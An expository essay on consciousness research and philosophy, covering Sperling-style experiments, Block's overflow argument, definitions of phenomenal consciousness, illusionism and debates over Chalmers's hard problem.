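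An experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960 gives the idea better support. He flashed grids of letters, such as three rows of four, for about a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all or almost all of the letters, but they could name only three or four. In other trials, a high, medium or low tone sounded just after the letters vanished to indicate the top, middle or bottom row. People could then name about 3.5 of the four letters in that row. Because they did not know beforehand which row it would be, they must have had information about roughly 3.5 letters in every row, or 10.5 of the 12, when the tone sounded. If the tone came half a second later, they could name only about 1.5 letters in the row.

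Victor Lamme's laboratory in Amsterdam found a longer-lasting effect. People saw eight rectangles, some upright and some lying flat, then a blank screen, then eight rectangles again, and had to say whether the one indicated by a line had turned. When the line appeared only with the second display, they performed as if they remembered about four of the eight. When it appeared during the blank, the figure was about seven after one second, six after two and a half, and five after four, according to Block's 2011 review, *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access*.

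People might have been reading off an afterimage in the eye. To test this, the Amsterdam group used 32 items, in black and white or in red and grey of matched brightness. The retinal cells mainly responsible for afterimages do not distinguish that red from that grey. With a cue after a hundredth of a second, people got 30 of the black-and-white items right but 20 of the red and grey ones. With a cue after a second or more, the difference disappeared, so afterimages were no longer contributing. In another experiment, a magnetic pulse to a frontal area important for working memory (the small store that holds what we are currently thinking about) impaired performance when the cue came late but not when the cue came during the blank. This suggests that the larger store is at least partly a separate system.

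Block's overflow argument runs as follows:

1. Just before the cue, the brain holds specific information about nearly all the items.
2. People experience nearly all the items, in enough detail to tell them apart.
3. They can bring only about four of them into working memory, where they can report them and reason about them.
4. So experience has a larger capacity than access.

Few of his critics dispute that the brain holds the information, but most deny that people experience all of it and offer other accounts of what happens before the cue.

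| Reading | What people experience before the cue | What the cue does |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | Nearly all the letters, with their particular shapes | Gives access to letters they already experience |
| Generic experience | A few letters, and an impression of other letters with no particular identity | Brings letters that the brain has stored unconsciously into experience |
| Partial awareness | Scattered fragments and features of letters | Combines the fragments with unconscious information to make whole letters |

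Cohen and Dennett defend the generic reading in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011). They cite a reading experiment in which every word except the one the reader was looking at turned into a row of x's. Readers did not notice, though they noticed at once if the rest of the page went blank. They were aware that there were other words, but not which words they were. Cohen and Dennett add that we have access to this vague background, because we always spread some attention beyond what we are focusing on.

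Block finds it hard to make sense of generic experience, which would mean that people in the Amsterdam experiment experienced rectangles that were longer in one direction than the other, but neither upright nor flat. He also argues that unconscious memory is too weak to explain how well they did. In one study, people who said they had seen nothing could still compare the tilt of a hidden grid with that of another grid up to five seconds later, but they were right only a little over 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The Amsterdam subjects kept track of five rectangles for four seconds. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experimenters had deliberately made the grid hard to see. The rectangles were in plain view, so an unconscious trace of one might be much stronger.

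Sid Kouider, Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues tested partial awareness by adding rotated or mirror-reversed letters to a Sperling display. When one of these appeared in a row that the tone had not cued, people sometimes reported seeing the ordinary letter, as if they had filled in the rest from fragments. Block points out that the experimenters had lowered the contrast of the display and followed it with a masking pattern. People named only about 1.5 of the four letters in the cued row, which implies a total of 4.4 out of 12, hardly more than working memory holds. These changes had almost erased the memory store being tested, and even so the illusion occurred only 10–15% of the time. Block can accept that people experience fragments, as long as the fragments are enough to tell letters apart.

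Another objection accepts that experience is rich but denies that access is so narrow. Gross and Flombaum (2017), in *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?*, reject the usual picture of a large early store feeding a small later one. If working memory is a flexible resource that we can spread thinly over everything we see, we may have some access to all the letters, and experience would not overflow access.

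### The perfect experiment

Cohen and Dennett argue that no experiment could support a theory on which experience has its own basis in the brain, separate from attention, memory, language and decision. In their thought experiment, surgeons isolate the areas of a person's brain that process colour. These areas still respond to colour exactly as before, but they can no longer send signals to the parts of the brain that serve thought and speech. The rest of the visual system works normally.

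Someone now shows you a red apple. You recognise it as an apple but say that you see no colour. Even if this shade of red used to make you tense, it no longer does, because the surgery also cut off your emotional reactions to colour. Yet according to a theory on which activity in the colour areas is sufficient for an experience of red, you are having one. Your sincere denial doesn't count against the theory, because your speech is no longer connected to the colour areas. Cohen and Dennett conclude that if this experiment couldn't refute the theory, nothing could. They call the hard problem an impossible problem because it separates experience from the only things that let anyone study it.

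Their own view does not require behaviour for consciousness. A completely paralysed patient who cannot even blink can be fully conscious if she can still attend to what she hears and remember it.

Block replies that the argument has the wrong target. The Sperling experiment involves letters that people do not access, but none that they could not access, since a tone could have picked out any row. Similarly, not everyone can win a lottery, but it doesn't follow that some ticket cannot win. He also objects to treating unconscious storage as a default that stands until someone disproves it. He thinks we should ask which hypothesis the evidence as a whole supports better.

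The lottery reply is a good defence of overflow, but it depends on a stricter notion of access than the 1995 definition might suggest. If "available" means only that a person could retrieve a content with the right cue, all 12 letters are access conscious and the experiment does not separate experience from access. Block needs access to mean that a content has reached working memory or could be used with no further step. The reply is also less helpful to theories on which activity in the visual areas is sufficient for experience, since these seem to imply that the isolated colour areas do have an experience of red. Block could say that such activity amounts to an experience only when certain other conditions hold, and that the surgery might remove some of them.

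Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, adds that the thought experiment at best challenges the idea of experience that has no function at all. Making someone tense is a function, but it is not reasoning or report, so experience could lack cognitive access and still have effects that an experimenter might detect. He also doubts that the opposite claim, that experience *requires* access, is any easier to test. A later section discusses whether a theory that no experiment could refute is unscientific.

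### The methodological puzzle

In 2007 Block described what he called the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. To find out what happens in the brain when someone has an experience, we start with clear cases, in which people tell us what they are experiencing, and look for what those cases have in common. But people can report only experiences they have access to, so the brain activity we find might belong to the experience, the access or both. To decide whether a state that nobody can report is an experience, we would already have to know whether the processes that make reports possible are part of experience.

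Block's *Consciousness, Big Science and Conceptual Clarity* describes GK, a patient with damage to the parietal lobe. He could identify a single object on either side, but when there were objects on both sides, he denied seeing the one on the left. When that object was a face, the area of his brain that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported seeing one. People who report seeing a face differ from people who deny it in the activity of their frontal and parietal lobes, which serve access. Whether GK experienced the face without knowing it therefore depends on whether that activity is part of the experience, which is the question at issue.

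Phillips shows how the puzzle undermines a series of experiments. He accepts the experimenters' claims about what information the brain held and disputes only their claims about which of it people experienced. In a study by Bronfman and colleagues, for example, people saw rows of coloured letters and could judge better than chance how varied the colours were in rows that no cue had picked out. The researchers concluded that people experienced the individual colours. Phillips replies that they may have experienced only a general variety of colour, which the brain derived from unconscious information.

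The same objection applies to Block's critics. Ward and colleagues found that most people in a similar experiment reported only a general sense of colour, and that nobody noticed when the colours in the uncued rows swapped places. The missed swap doesn't show that people had only a generic experience of colour, because both sides agree that the individual colours never reach the memory that people use for reports and comparisons. Both should therefore expect people to miss the swap, whether or not they experienced the colours. Experiments in which people report nothing don't obviously avoid this problem either, since a person who says nothing may still have access to what she sees.

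Block bet at a conference in 2012 that the dispute would be over within ten years. In 2018 Phillips concluded that we don't know whether consciousness requires cognitive access, and that we don't currently know how to find out. He allows that someone may discover a way, but he is not persuaded by the proposal to treat experience as a natural kind and look for its signature in the brain.

### Two concepts, perhaps one phenomenon

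Block's distinction does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. Even in 1995 he allowed that experience and access might be much the same thing in the brain while differing as concepts. The comparison with the Florentines fails here. Heat and temperature vary independently, so two tests ranked the same sources in opposite orders, but nobody has yet found a case in which experience is plainly present and access plainly absent, or the reverse. A better comparison may be with "the morning star" and "the evening star", two concepts that people applied at different times of day and that both turned out to refer to Venus.

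In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett argues that experience and access are one phenomenon. He suggests that consciousness is like fame in the brain. Fame is being known to many people, not an effect of being known to them, and in the same way consciousness is the wide availability of a content in the brain, not an effect of that availability. *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (Block 2001) answers that functionalists like Dennett identify consciousness with a role, whereas Block identifies it with the biological state that plays the role. They could disagree about this even if experience and access always occurred together.

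Nagel's phrase gives some support to the view that experience never occurs without access. If there is something it is like *for the subject*, the subject must presumably be in touch with the experience somehow. *Cognitive Access* (2011), a critical response to Block, points out that Block accepts this and claims only that we can experience more than we can *cognitively* access. It objects that no one has yet given an adequate account of what the other kind of access would be.

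Mudrik and colleagues propose that we stop speaking of two kinds of consciousness. On their definition, a state is conscious only if its content is of a kind that could feel like something *and* the system has access to it. A state that meets only one condition is unconscious. They hope this will reconcile theories that focus on sensory areas with theories that focus on frontal areas, since each would explain one condition. Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction* (2026), replies that Block's opponents cannot win the argument by definition. If we called every unaccessed state unconscious, we would still want to know whether some of those states feel like something, and we would need a new word to ask the question. This seems right, though the proposal could still be a useful guess about how the brain works.

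Block's distinction partly supports Chalmers, since it implies that someone who asks why access comes with experience is not simply confused about words. But neither the distinction nor evidence for overflow can show that experience is non-physical. If Block is right about Sperling's letters, experience depends more on activity in the visual areas than in the frontal ones, and Chalmers could still ask why that activity comes with experience.

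## Can experience be defined without assuming an answer?

Qualia are often defined as what it is like to have mental states, and "phenomenally conscious" is defined with the same phrase. A common explanation of the phrase is that a conscious state has a qualitative feel, and Chalmers uses "qualia" as a short name for qualitative feels. Hacker (2002), in *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?*, collects such definitions from philosophers and neuroscientists. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, complains that philosophers can state many of their problems about the mind only in technical terms defined by one another. He thinks questions about qualia are too poorly defined to be worth pursuing, a position he calls qualia quietism.

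A circle of definitions is harmless if at least one of the words gets its meaning from somewhere else. Every dictionary is ultimately circular, and people can use one because they already know some of the words in it. In this case, the meaning might come from ordinary English, if any speaker understands Nagel's phrase, or from examples. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, remarks that it is easier to give examples of qualia than to define the word, and his example is the way a glass of milk looks to you at sunset.

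### "What it is like" as a piece of English

Nagel's phrase "what it is like" does not express a comparison, though the word "like" suggests one. If it did, Chalmers's remark that there is nothing it is like to be a zombie would mean that nothing resembles a zombie, which is false because zombies are copies of us. Farrell uses this example in *‘What it is like’ talk is not technical talk* (2016) to show that the phrase needs explaining.

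One popular explanation, from David Lewis, is that philosophers use these familiar words in a technical sense, as physicists do with "work". If Lewis is right, the phrase cannot remove the circularity, because someone still has to explain the technical sense. Niikawa (2021) points out in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness* that this explanation then provides the whole definition.

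Farrell thinks Lewis is wrong to treat "what it is like" as a technical term. People who introduce a technical term normally say that they are doing so. Nagel did this for "subjective character" but not for "what it is like", and neither did Bertrand Russell, who wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1926 that we know what it is like to see a star. Writers outside philosophy had been using the phrase in the same way for decades. An 1891 article describes someone who does not know what it is like to be scorched by lightning but has suffered from unrequited longing. In a 1912 translation of Chekhov's *The Sea-gull*, Nina asks a writer what it is like to be famous, then immediately asks what sensations it gives him. A 1938 newspaper describes a blind man who regretted that he had lost his sight too early to remember what it is like to see.

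Hacker thinks the phrase "there is something it is like" is a muddle. "What is it like for you to hear again?" is good English. It asks for the person's attitude to hearing again, and the answer might be "wonderful" or "strange". If she answers "wonderful", we may conclude that there is something which it *is* for her to hear again, namely wonderful. Hacker denies that we may conclude that there is something it is *like*, because that wording belongs to comparisons and she has not compared her hearing to anything.

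Farrell's old examples don't quite meet this objection, since they are all questions or clauses such as "know what it is like", and Hacker objects to "there is something it is like". But the grammatical point matters little, because anyone who dislikes Nagel's wording can say instead that the question "What is it like for her?" has an answer.

Hacker's more serious objection is that the question often has no answer. Suppose you see a lamp post and then a postbox. These are different experiences because they are of different things, but neither pleases, annoys or interests you, so Hacker says that neither has any feel. Smelling roses is also a different experience from smelling lilac, yet both may feel "delightful". (The scents differ, but Hacker counts a scent as something we smell, not a quality of the smelling.) If he is right, a definition in terms of what it is like leaves out most of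 what we perceive.

This argument depends on reading the question as only about attitudes, but Farrell's examples suggest that English speakers do not always read it that way. The blind man's regret, for example, was presumably not about forgetting whether seeing was pleasant.

Another objection is that the phrase applies too widely. The philosopher Paul Snowdon thinks that people who use it to describe experience say something either false or trivial. He points out that we can ask what it will be like for the British economy to enter the euro zone, even though an economy doesn't feel anything. Stoljar's account in *The Semantics of ‘What it’s like’ and the Nature of Consciousness* (2016) can allow for such cases because it covers only the typical contexts in which people use the phrase. In those contexts, saying that there is something it is like for you to have a headache means that there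 is some way you feel as a result of having it.

Stoljar needs a stricter version to define a conscious state, because an unconscious wish to do something wrong might happen to make you feel sick and still be unconscious. He therefore requires that the feeling come from the nature of the state itself. He concludes that Nagel's definition is informative and does not by itself imply that people are aware of being in their conscious states.

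Unlike Stoljar, Eric Lormand gave the phrase a specially perceptual meaning. Hellie (2007), in *'There's something it's like' and the structure of consciousness*, rejects this and lists at least four candidate meanings. On one, the experience is some way "as regards its subject", and on another, it is some way in the subject's awareness. The second reading rules out by definition any experience of which the subject is unaware.

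According to the *Symposium on Joseph Gottlieb's "Verbal Disputes in the Theory of Consciousness"*, Gottlieb traces a long-running dispute to this ambiguity. Higher-order theorists hold that a state is conscious only if its subject is aware of being in it, and they take Nagel's phrase to be about how the state seems to its subject. First-order theorists deny that such awareness is needed and read the phrase as Stoljar does. Both sides can accept the same wording and still disagree about whether consciousness requires this awareness.

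Some philosophers now think that "like" in "what it's like" means "resembles" after all. In *Two Notions of Resemblance and the Semantics of 'What it's Like'*, D'Ambrosio and Stoljar compare "resemble" to verbs such as "want". You can want a dog without wanting any particular dog. Similarly, they suggest, an event can resemble something without resembling any particular thing. On this reading, the resemblance account is equivalent to several of its supposed rivals.

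There is a fairly strong case for treating Nagel's phrase as ordinary English. But Stoljar explains it using "feels", a word closely related to "experience". His explanation helps someone who understands "feels" and wonders what philosophers are talking about, but it adds nothing for a critic who suspects that all such words carry a hidden assumption.

### Pointing to examples

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wrote his definition in 2016 for one such critic, Keith Frankish, a leading defender of illusionism. Frankish had challenged believers in phenomenal consciousness to say what they believe in. If their definition includes doubtful claims, such as that phenomenal consciousness is non-physical or that we cannot be wrong about it, then what they define probably doesn't exist. If they remove all such claims, the definition seems to describe only something that nobody finds puzzling, such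 as a tendency to make certain judgements.

Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* begins by explaining why the usual kinds of definition fail. We can define a rectangle by its parts, as a flat four-sided figure with right angles, but Schwitzgebel thinks the concept of consciousness has no parts. Even if it has some, listing them in the definition now would beg the question against researchers who reject the list. We can define a heart by its function, as the organ that pumps blood, but researchers disagree about what experience does, or whether it does anything. Synonyms don't help either, because Frankish can make the same challenge about "qualia" or "stream of experience".

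Schwitzgebel therefore defines consciousness by example, as one might explain "furniture" by saying that it includes tables, chairs, desks and lamps but not doors, sinks or vacuum cleaners. A listener will then probably count a dresser as furniture but not a ballpoint pen. The table gives some of his examples for consciousness.

| | Conscious | Not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| The senses | The colours you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes; the taste of a drink | The smoothness of a desk that you can see but are not touching; a picture that a screen shows for a few milliseconds and then masks |
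| Thought | Thinking "what a jerk!"; imagining the tune of "Happy Birthday" | Your readiness to answer "twenty-four" before anyone asks you what six times four is; your standing intention to have lunch at 11:45 |
| The body | A headache | The growth of your fingernails; the absorption of fats in your intestines |
| Sleep | Dreams | Dreamless sleep |

His examples of conscious experience also include vivid emotions, such as sudden fear in a near-accident on the road, and other people's experiences of all these kinds. He defines phenomenal consciousness as "the most folk psychologically obvious thing or feature" that the conscious examples have and the others lack, where folk psychology is our everyday understanding of minds.

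Defining a term by example works only if the audience settles on one category that fits the examples. Schwitzgebel imagines teaching "rectangle" to his eight-year-old daughter by drawing rectangles on the left side of an envelope and other shapes on the right, all in blue pen. She could in principle conclude that a rectangle has to be blue, or on the left, but eight-year-olds don't think like that. Readers could invent odd features that fit the examples in the table, such as being conscious and within 30 miles of the Earth's surface, or pick a feature from a scientific theory, such as being available to the global workspace. Schwitzgebel asks them not to be clever and to choose the obvious feature.

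Schwitzgebel's examples might still fit two fairly natural categories, consciousness in general and consciousness accompanied by attention. Some researchers think that you constantly feel your feet in your shoes, and others think that you feel them only when you attend to them. Schwitzgebel keeps this case out of both lists of examples and says that he means whichever concept leaves the question open. The letters in Sperling's displays would be another contentious case that the definition couldn't settle. The definition also leaves open whether snails are conscious. Defining "conscious" as sensitive to touch would make snails conscious by definition, while defining it as able to report one's states would make them unconscious.

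Under what Schwitzgebel calls the wonderfulness condition, a good definition must let us wonder, at least for a while, how experience relates to the brain's functions. But we can wonder about something that reasoning alone will later settle. For example, someone might reasonably wonder where the curve *y* = *x*² − 2*x* + 2 crosses the horizontal axis. Rewriting the right-hand side as (*x* − 1)² + 1 shows that it never does, because *y* is always at least 1. The wonderfulness condition is therefore compatible with physicalism, and even with a proof that experience is a function of the brain. Chalmers's argument for the hard problem also requires the question to remain open after we have explained all the functions.

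Schwitzgebel says that his definition assumes very little about the nature of consciousness, but he does assume that the everyday category is in good order. There are three ways in which it might not be:

- It could be empty, if nothing has the feature that people have in mind.
- It could be broken, if what people have in mind does not make sense.
- It could be a hodgepodge, if pains, dreams and sights have nothing important in common.

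He thinks we can safely assume that none of these is true. Some versions of panpsychism (the view that mind is everywhere in nature) imply that the negative examples are conscious too. If they are, he suggests, we could still mean the feature we wrongly believed they lacked.

### Classic, diet and zero qualia

Frankish had argued years earlier that there is no innocent concept of this kind. In his guest post *Qualia: The real thing* (2007), he distinguishes three ideas of what a theory of consciousness must explain.

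Classic qualia are intrinsic, ineffable and private. The reddish feel of seeing an apple is intrinsic if it belongs to the experience itself and does not consist in the experience's representing something red. It is ineffable if no words can capture it, and private if only the person having the experience can know it. Physicalists doubt that such properties could be physical, so many of them set the classic notion aside and say that only the subjective feel of experience needs explaining, whatever its nature turns out to be. Frankish calls this weaker notion diet qualia. He also defines zero qualia, the properties of an experience that lead us to *judge* that it has classic qualia. Zero qualia could be ordinary properties of the brain.

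His argument is that diet qualia must collapse into one of the other two:

1. Diet qualia are supposed to be more than zero qualia, because a state might make you judge that it has a feel without having one.
2. So a state that has only zero qualia lacks something, and the missing thing is the feel.
3. If the feel is intrinsic, ineffable and private, it is a classic quale.
4. If the feel only *seems* to be intrinsic, ineffable and private, we have to ask what "seems" means. If it means that we are disposed to judge it so, we are back with zero qualia. If it means something more, Frankish cannot see what this could be except the feel of classic qualia.
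5. So the notion of diet qualia has no content of its own.

Frankish (2012) argues in *Quining diet qualia* that nothing phenomenal remains once we take away the special properties of classic qualia. If he is right, a physicalist who rejects classic qualia should accept that there are only zero qualia to explain.

A reader of the 2007 post objected by imagining a drug that makes someone insist she is experiencing red, although the usual cause of such judgements is missing. The reader argued that we would say the drug had caused a mistake, and that people in the normal case really do experience red. Frankish agreed that we might want to separate the two cases sharply, but denied that this gives the normal case a subjective redness, unless the normal cause of the judgement is itself a classic quale.

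The argument depends heavily on its fourth step, in which Frankish challenges his opponents to say what a feel is without mentioning the classic properties. They may be unable to, but this could be because the concept is too basic to explain in other words. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with the word "pink", which someone can learn by seeing pink shirts, cherry blossom and ham, along with some reds and pale blues for contrast. It would be odd for her to insist on an account of the nature of pink before agreeing that there are pink things.

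Unlike pink things, however, experiences are not in plain view of both teacher and learner. The philosopher François Kammerer raised this difficulty in the comments on Schwitzgebel's first version, the blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness, Conceptualized as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016). When we turn our attention inward and think "that kind of thing", we either have some idea of what kind we mean or we don't. If we do, the idea may already contain doubtful claims. Kammerer thinks it does, because we cannot make sense of something that appears to us exactly as a pain does without being a pain. If we have no such idea, our brains are merely sorting states under a label that carries no information about them, and we have only zero qualia.

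Schwitzgebel replied that we do have some implicit idea of what experiences have in common, but that it need not contain anything problematic. Kammerer answered that Schwitzgebel should then say what the idea is. In *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, Kammerer (2025) now holds that this concept is "explicitly innocent but implicitly loaded". He may be right about how many people think of their experiences, but it doesn't follow that these beliefs fix what the word refers to, since people can successfully point to something while holding false beliefs about it.

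### What illusionists can accept

In *Not Disillusioned* (Frankish 2016), a reply to Schwitzgebel, Frankish agrees that Schwitzgebel has identified an important everyday category, and that it is the one theorists should be studying. Illusionists accept that there are pains, dreams and sights, that we can recognise them in ourselves, and that they have some feature in common. They say this feature is a set of properties that dispose us to judge that these states have qualia. Frankish therefore thinks that Schwitzgebel has not met his challenge to find a concept that illusionists must reject and physicalists can accept. But he credits Schwitzgebel with a neutral description of what both sides are trying to explain, which is perhaps more valuable.

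This is compatible with what Schwitzgebel wrote. He says outright that he does not mean a disposition to judge, but he excludes it only as the meaning of the word. In the comments on his blog post he allows that conscious experience might turn out to consist in such dispositions. Frankish doesn't have to give up his case against diet qualia either, because that case is about a supposed property of experiences, and Schwitzgebel's definition picks out a group of states without saying what property unites them.

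Frankish responds to Mandik's complaint that "phenomenal" has no clear content by describing how people pick up the concept. They attend to how pain feels or coffee smells, and wonder where the colour of an after-image is. They imagine zombies, hear that science has moved colours from objects into the mind, and learn theoretical claims, for instance that experiences are private. He calls this the phenomenality language game. He doubts that the resulting concept is fully coherent, but he thinks it has enough content for illusionists to deny that it applies to anything.

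For each of these ingredients, Niikawa asks whether we could reasonably doubt that anything fits it. A reasonable doubt needs a good reason, such as a conflict with physicalism.

| What the definition says about experience | Can we reasonably doubt that it exists? |
|---|---|
| There is some way we feel in virtue of being in the state | No |
| It is what we pick out when we attend to, say, a migraine and name it | No |
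| It is different from anything physical or functional | Yes |
| It *seems* different from anything physical or functional | No |
| It contains the colours, tastes and smells we experience | No |
| It is ineffable, intrinsic or private | Yes |
| If we seem to have it, we have it | Disputed |

Niikawa defends the first row by comparing a headache with a hair falling out. You don't feel anything when a hair falls out, and denying that you feel any way in virtue of having a headache would treat the headache as the same in this respect. Niikawa expects that illusionists would not say this. People dispute the last row only because they disagree about the third. An illusionist can grant that anyone who seems to feel something does feel something, unless "feel" already implies something non-physical.

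Niikawa concludes that the dispute between illusionists and their opponents is essentially about terminology, because neither side doubts that phenomenal consciousness exists in the senses marked "no", and both accept that its existence can be doubted in the senses marked "yes". They disagree only about whether to define phenomenal consciousness as different from the physical and functional.

The first row is less secure than Niikawa suggests. In his 2016 reply, Frankish writes that our present notion of what-it's-like-ness is not a functional one, and he expects that we may one day replace it with one that is. So an illusionist who agrees that you feel some way when your head aches may mean something by "feel" that Chalmers would not recognise as a feeling. If so, they accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. A later section discusses whether they are then disagreeing about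 the world.

Defining consciousness by example is useful even when people disagree about its nature. Schwitzgebel compares consciousness with the stars. Ancient observers were wrong about what stars were, and probably counted some planets among them, but they were talking about mostly the same things as modern astronomers. Similarly, Chalmers and Frankish can both accept the examples in Schwitzgebel's table as the states that a theory of consciousness has to explain, which answers the objection that the word is defined only by its synonyms. But just as nobody could have learned what stars are made of from a list of them, we can't tell from the examples whether conscious states are united by a function, a kind of brain activity or something non-physical. Someone who accepts all the examples can still reject Chalmers's premise that "experience" does not mean the performance of any function.

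## Is the hard problem produced by the way consciousness is defined?

Chalmers's premise about what "experience" means doesn't come from Schwitzgebel's examples, so anyone who holds it must have got it elsewhere. Rosenthal and Weisberg think it comes from a bad choice of concept. They call a concept of consciousness inscrutable if it implies that consciousness can be explained only in terms that mean roughly the same thing, such as "experience" or "what it's like". A scrutable concept allows other explanations but doesn't guarantee one. Followers of the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, for example, explain consciousness by the way mental states are about things, but hold that this "aboutness" has no physical explanation.

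Rosenthal and Weisberg think that Nagel, Jackson, Block, Levine and Chalmers use an inscrutable concept of consciousness, and that the hard problem follows from it. If consciousness is by definition something no mechanism could explain, then no mechanism explains it, and researchers who propose one will be told they have changed the subject.

Chalmers claims that "experience" is not a functional notion and that physical explanations account only for structure and function. He infers from these claims that no physical explanation of experience could be complete, rather than making this part of his definition. But the inference depends heavily on his claim about what "experience" means, and Rosenthal and Weisberg ask what justifies that claim.

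### What could justify an inscrutable concept?

Some philosophers, such as Philip Goff, appeal to revelation, the doctrine that you know the whole nature of an experience by having it. On this view, when you are in pain you know everything that pain is, and what you know is not physical. Rosenthal and Weisberg find this implausibly strong. Even if every conscious pain must hurt, and you always know that it hurts, it doesn't follow that you know everything that pain is. People also make mistakes about which conscious states they are in.

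Levine offered a more careful appeal to introspection in 2001. He argued that when we attend to an experience of red, we seem to find something "substantive and determinate". The redness seems to be really there and to be some definite way, whereas functionalists describe mental states by their tendencies and their relations to other states. Rosenthal and Weisberg answer that a functional state might merely appear substantive and determinate, and that a future theory might explain why. They accept that any theory of consciousness must explain such appearances or explain them away. This is a demanding requirement, since the way red appears is exactly what Levine wants a theory to explain.

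In the thought experiments about Nagel's bat, Jackson's Mary and Chalmers's zombies, we imagine that science is complete and judge what it would leave out. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that nobody can imagine a completed science, so we judge with the theories we have and our verdicts reflect our present ignorance. This is a fair objection to the Mary case, which depends on what she could work out from a vast body of undiscovered facts. It has less force against a claim about what "experience" means, because people usually know what they mean by a word before they have a theory of the thing, although a successful theory can change what they mean.

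Rosenthal and Weisberg argue that the main scientific theories already use scrutable concepts:

| Concept | A state is conscious when | Theory | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | its subject is aware of being in it | Higher-order theory | Some critics think the theory ties a state too loosely to our awareness of it |
| Functional | many systems in the mind can use it | Global workspace theory | It is unclear why wide availability should make a state feel like anything |
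| Neuro-sensory | it involves signals running back as well as forward in the brain's sensory areas | Recurrent processing theory | People could have experiences that they sincerely deny having |
| Information-theoretic | it integrates information in the right way | Integrated information theory | The starting assumptions are either too vague to support the theory or made to fit it |

Rosenthal is a leading higher-order theorist, and the two authors favour higher-order theory. They also use it to explain why consciousness seems inscrutable. On this view, the awareness that makes a state conscious is nearly always unconscious itself, so we notice the conscious state without noticing what makes it conscious.

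Their complaint about global workspace theory is a problem for their diagnosis. They ask why activity in the workspace should lead to there being something it is like for the subject, and add that asking this does not commit them to an inscrutable concept. But Chalmers put the same question to Baars in 1995. If people can ask it using a scrutable concept, the question does not come from the definition. An inscrutable concept adds only the claim that no theory could answer the question.

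### Water and H₂O

Rosenthal and Weisberg think there seems to be a hard problem because no theory of consciousness is generally accepted yet. Scientific explanations normally start from things that lack the feature being explained and reach it through many steps, each with its own theory. Nobody explains animals directly from atoms, and we shouldn't expect to explain experience directly from nerve cells. Rosenthal and Weisberg expect the intermediate steps to be psychological, with scientists explaining conscious states partly through mental states that are not conscious.

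Rosenthal and Weisberg predict that defenders of the hard problem will object that intuition alone should let us see how nerve cells could produce experience. They reply that this demand would create hard problems throughout science. Without any chemistry, nobody could make sense of the claim that water is H₂O, which seems obvious today only because we have absorbed the theory. Chemists ignored the old intuition and kept explaining and predicting things, and people stopped finding the intuition convincing.

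Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, warns that consciousness might still seem mysterious after scientists have a theory of it, because the theory may not give people a satisfying sense of understanding. If so, the remaining sense of mystery would not by itself count against the theory, but Rosenthal and Weisberg could not rely on it to fade.

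Whether the comparison with water is fair depends on what Chalmers requires of an explanation. He had already explained this in the 1990s, when other critics made similar comparisons. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), he answered 26 commentaries on his original paper, including those by Patricia Churchland and Dennett.

### Can a definition settle a scientific question?

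In *The Hornswoggle Problem* (1996), the philosopher Patricia Churchland accused Chalmers of deciding by definition something that only research could decide. Some scientists were exploring whether attention and short-term memory are essential parts of consciousness, partly because people can be unaware of something in front of them until their attention shifts to it. Churchland argued that if these scientists were wrong, the facts should show it, but that Chalmers, by dividing the problems into easy and hard, rejected their idea "on the strength of a proprietary definition".

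Chalmers agrees that attention and experience are closely linked, and says that his distinction allows for such links. He separates the question of how the brain performs the functions of attention from the question of why experience accompanies them. This answers part of the objection, because scientists can still discover that we experience only what we attend to. But if they propose that experience simply *is* a kind of attention, Chalmers will say on conceptual grounds that they have not explained it. Churchland is right that no experiment could change Chalmers's mind on this point.

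She also accuses him of arguing from ignorance. She argues that the "easy" problems are not easy. For example, you can sign your name with either hand, with a foot or with a pen in your mouth, and the signature is recognisably yours even though you use muscles that never learned to write it. Neuroscientists did not know how the brain manages this. People are also bad at guessing which problems can be solved. Astronomers once thought an oddity in Mercury's orbit was trivial, but it took Einstein's revolution in physics to explain it. Finding out what stars are made of seemed hopeless because nobody could fetch a sample, until scientists learned to identify elements from the light they give off when heated.

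Chalmers replies that "easy" is only a label and that he never argues from what we don't know or can't imagine. Finding the mechanism behind the signature is guaranteed to solve an easy problem, but he thinks it isn't guaranteed to explain experience, because experience involves more than a function. This is a good reply to the charge that he argues from ignorance, but it makes his argument depend even more on the premise about what "experience" means.

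Churchland also doubts that the class of experiences is as well defined as the label "the hard problem" suggests. Everyone agrees that it hurts when a brick falls on your bare foot, but other cases are less clear. Elizabeth Anscombe held that we can know where our limbs are without any sensation of their position, while Churchland is inclined to say that clenched fingers feel different from unclenched ones. It is also unclear whether moving your eyes or knowing which way is up feels like anything. Chalmers replies that fringe cases shouldn't make us doubt the clear ones, which are as hard to explain as ever.

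### Life, heat and light

Dennett (1996), in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, imagines a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are the easy problems of life. The hard problem, the vitalist says, is life itself, since we can imagine something that does all these things and isn't alive. Dennett thinks the only possible answer is that the vitalist can't really imagine this, because there is nothing more to being alive than doing such things. He thinks Chalmers makes the same mistake about consciousness.

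Dennett also invents a neuroscientist called Crock, who writes a book about vision and puts off the topic of "perception" until later. Brain scientists really did once treat seeing as the delivery of a picture to a screen in the brain, where the work of understanding it could begin. In fact that work starts on the retina, and once scientists have explained all its parts, no separate problem of perception remains. Dennett thinks the same holds for qualia, and that scientists who do not break them into functional parts from the start will create an artificial leftover that seems to need its own explanation.

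Chalmers had already answered the comparison with vitalism in 1995. In 1997 he adds that it is no accident that Dennett had to invent his vitalist, since real vitalists never asked why the functions of living things were "accompanied by life". Churchland does cite one real vitalist, her high-school biology teacher, who could not imagine how you could get living things out of dead molecules. He may have doubted that molecules could do what organisms do, or he may have thought that life involved something more than what organisms do.

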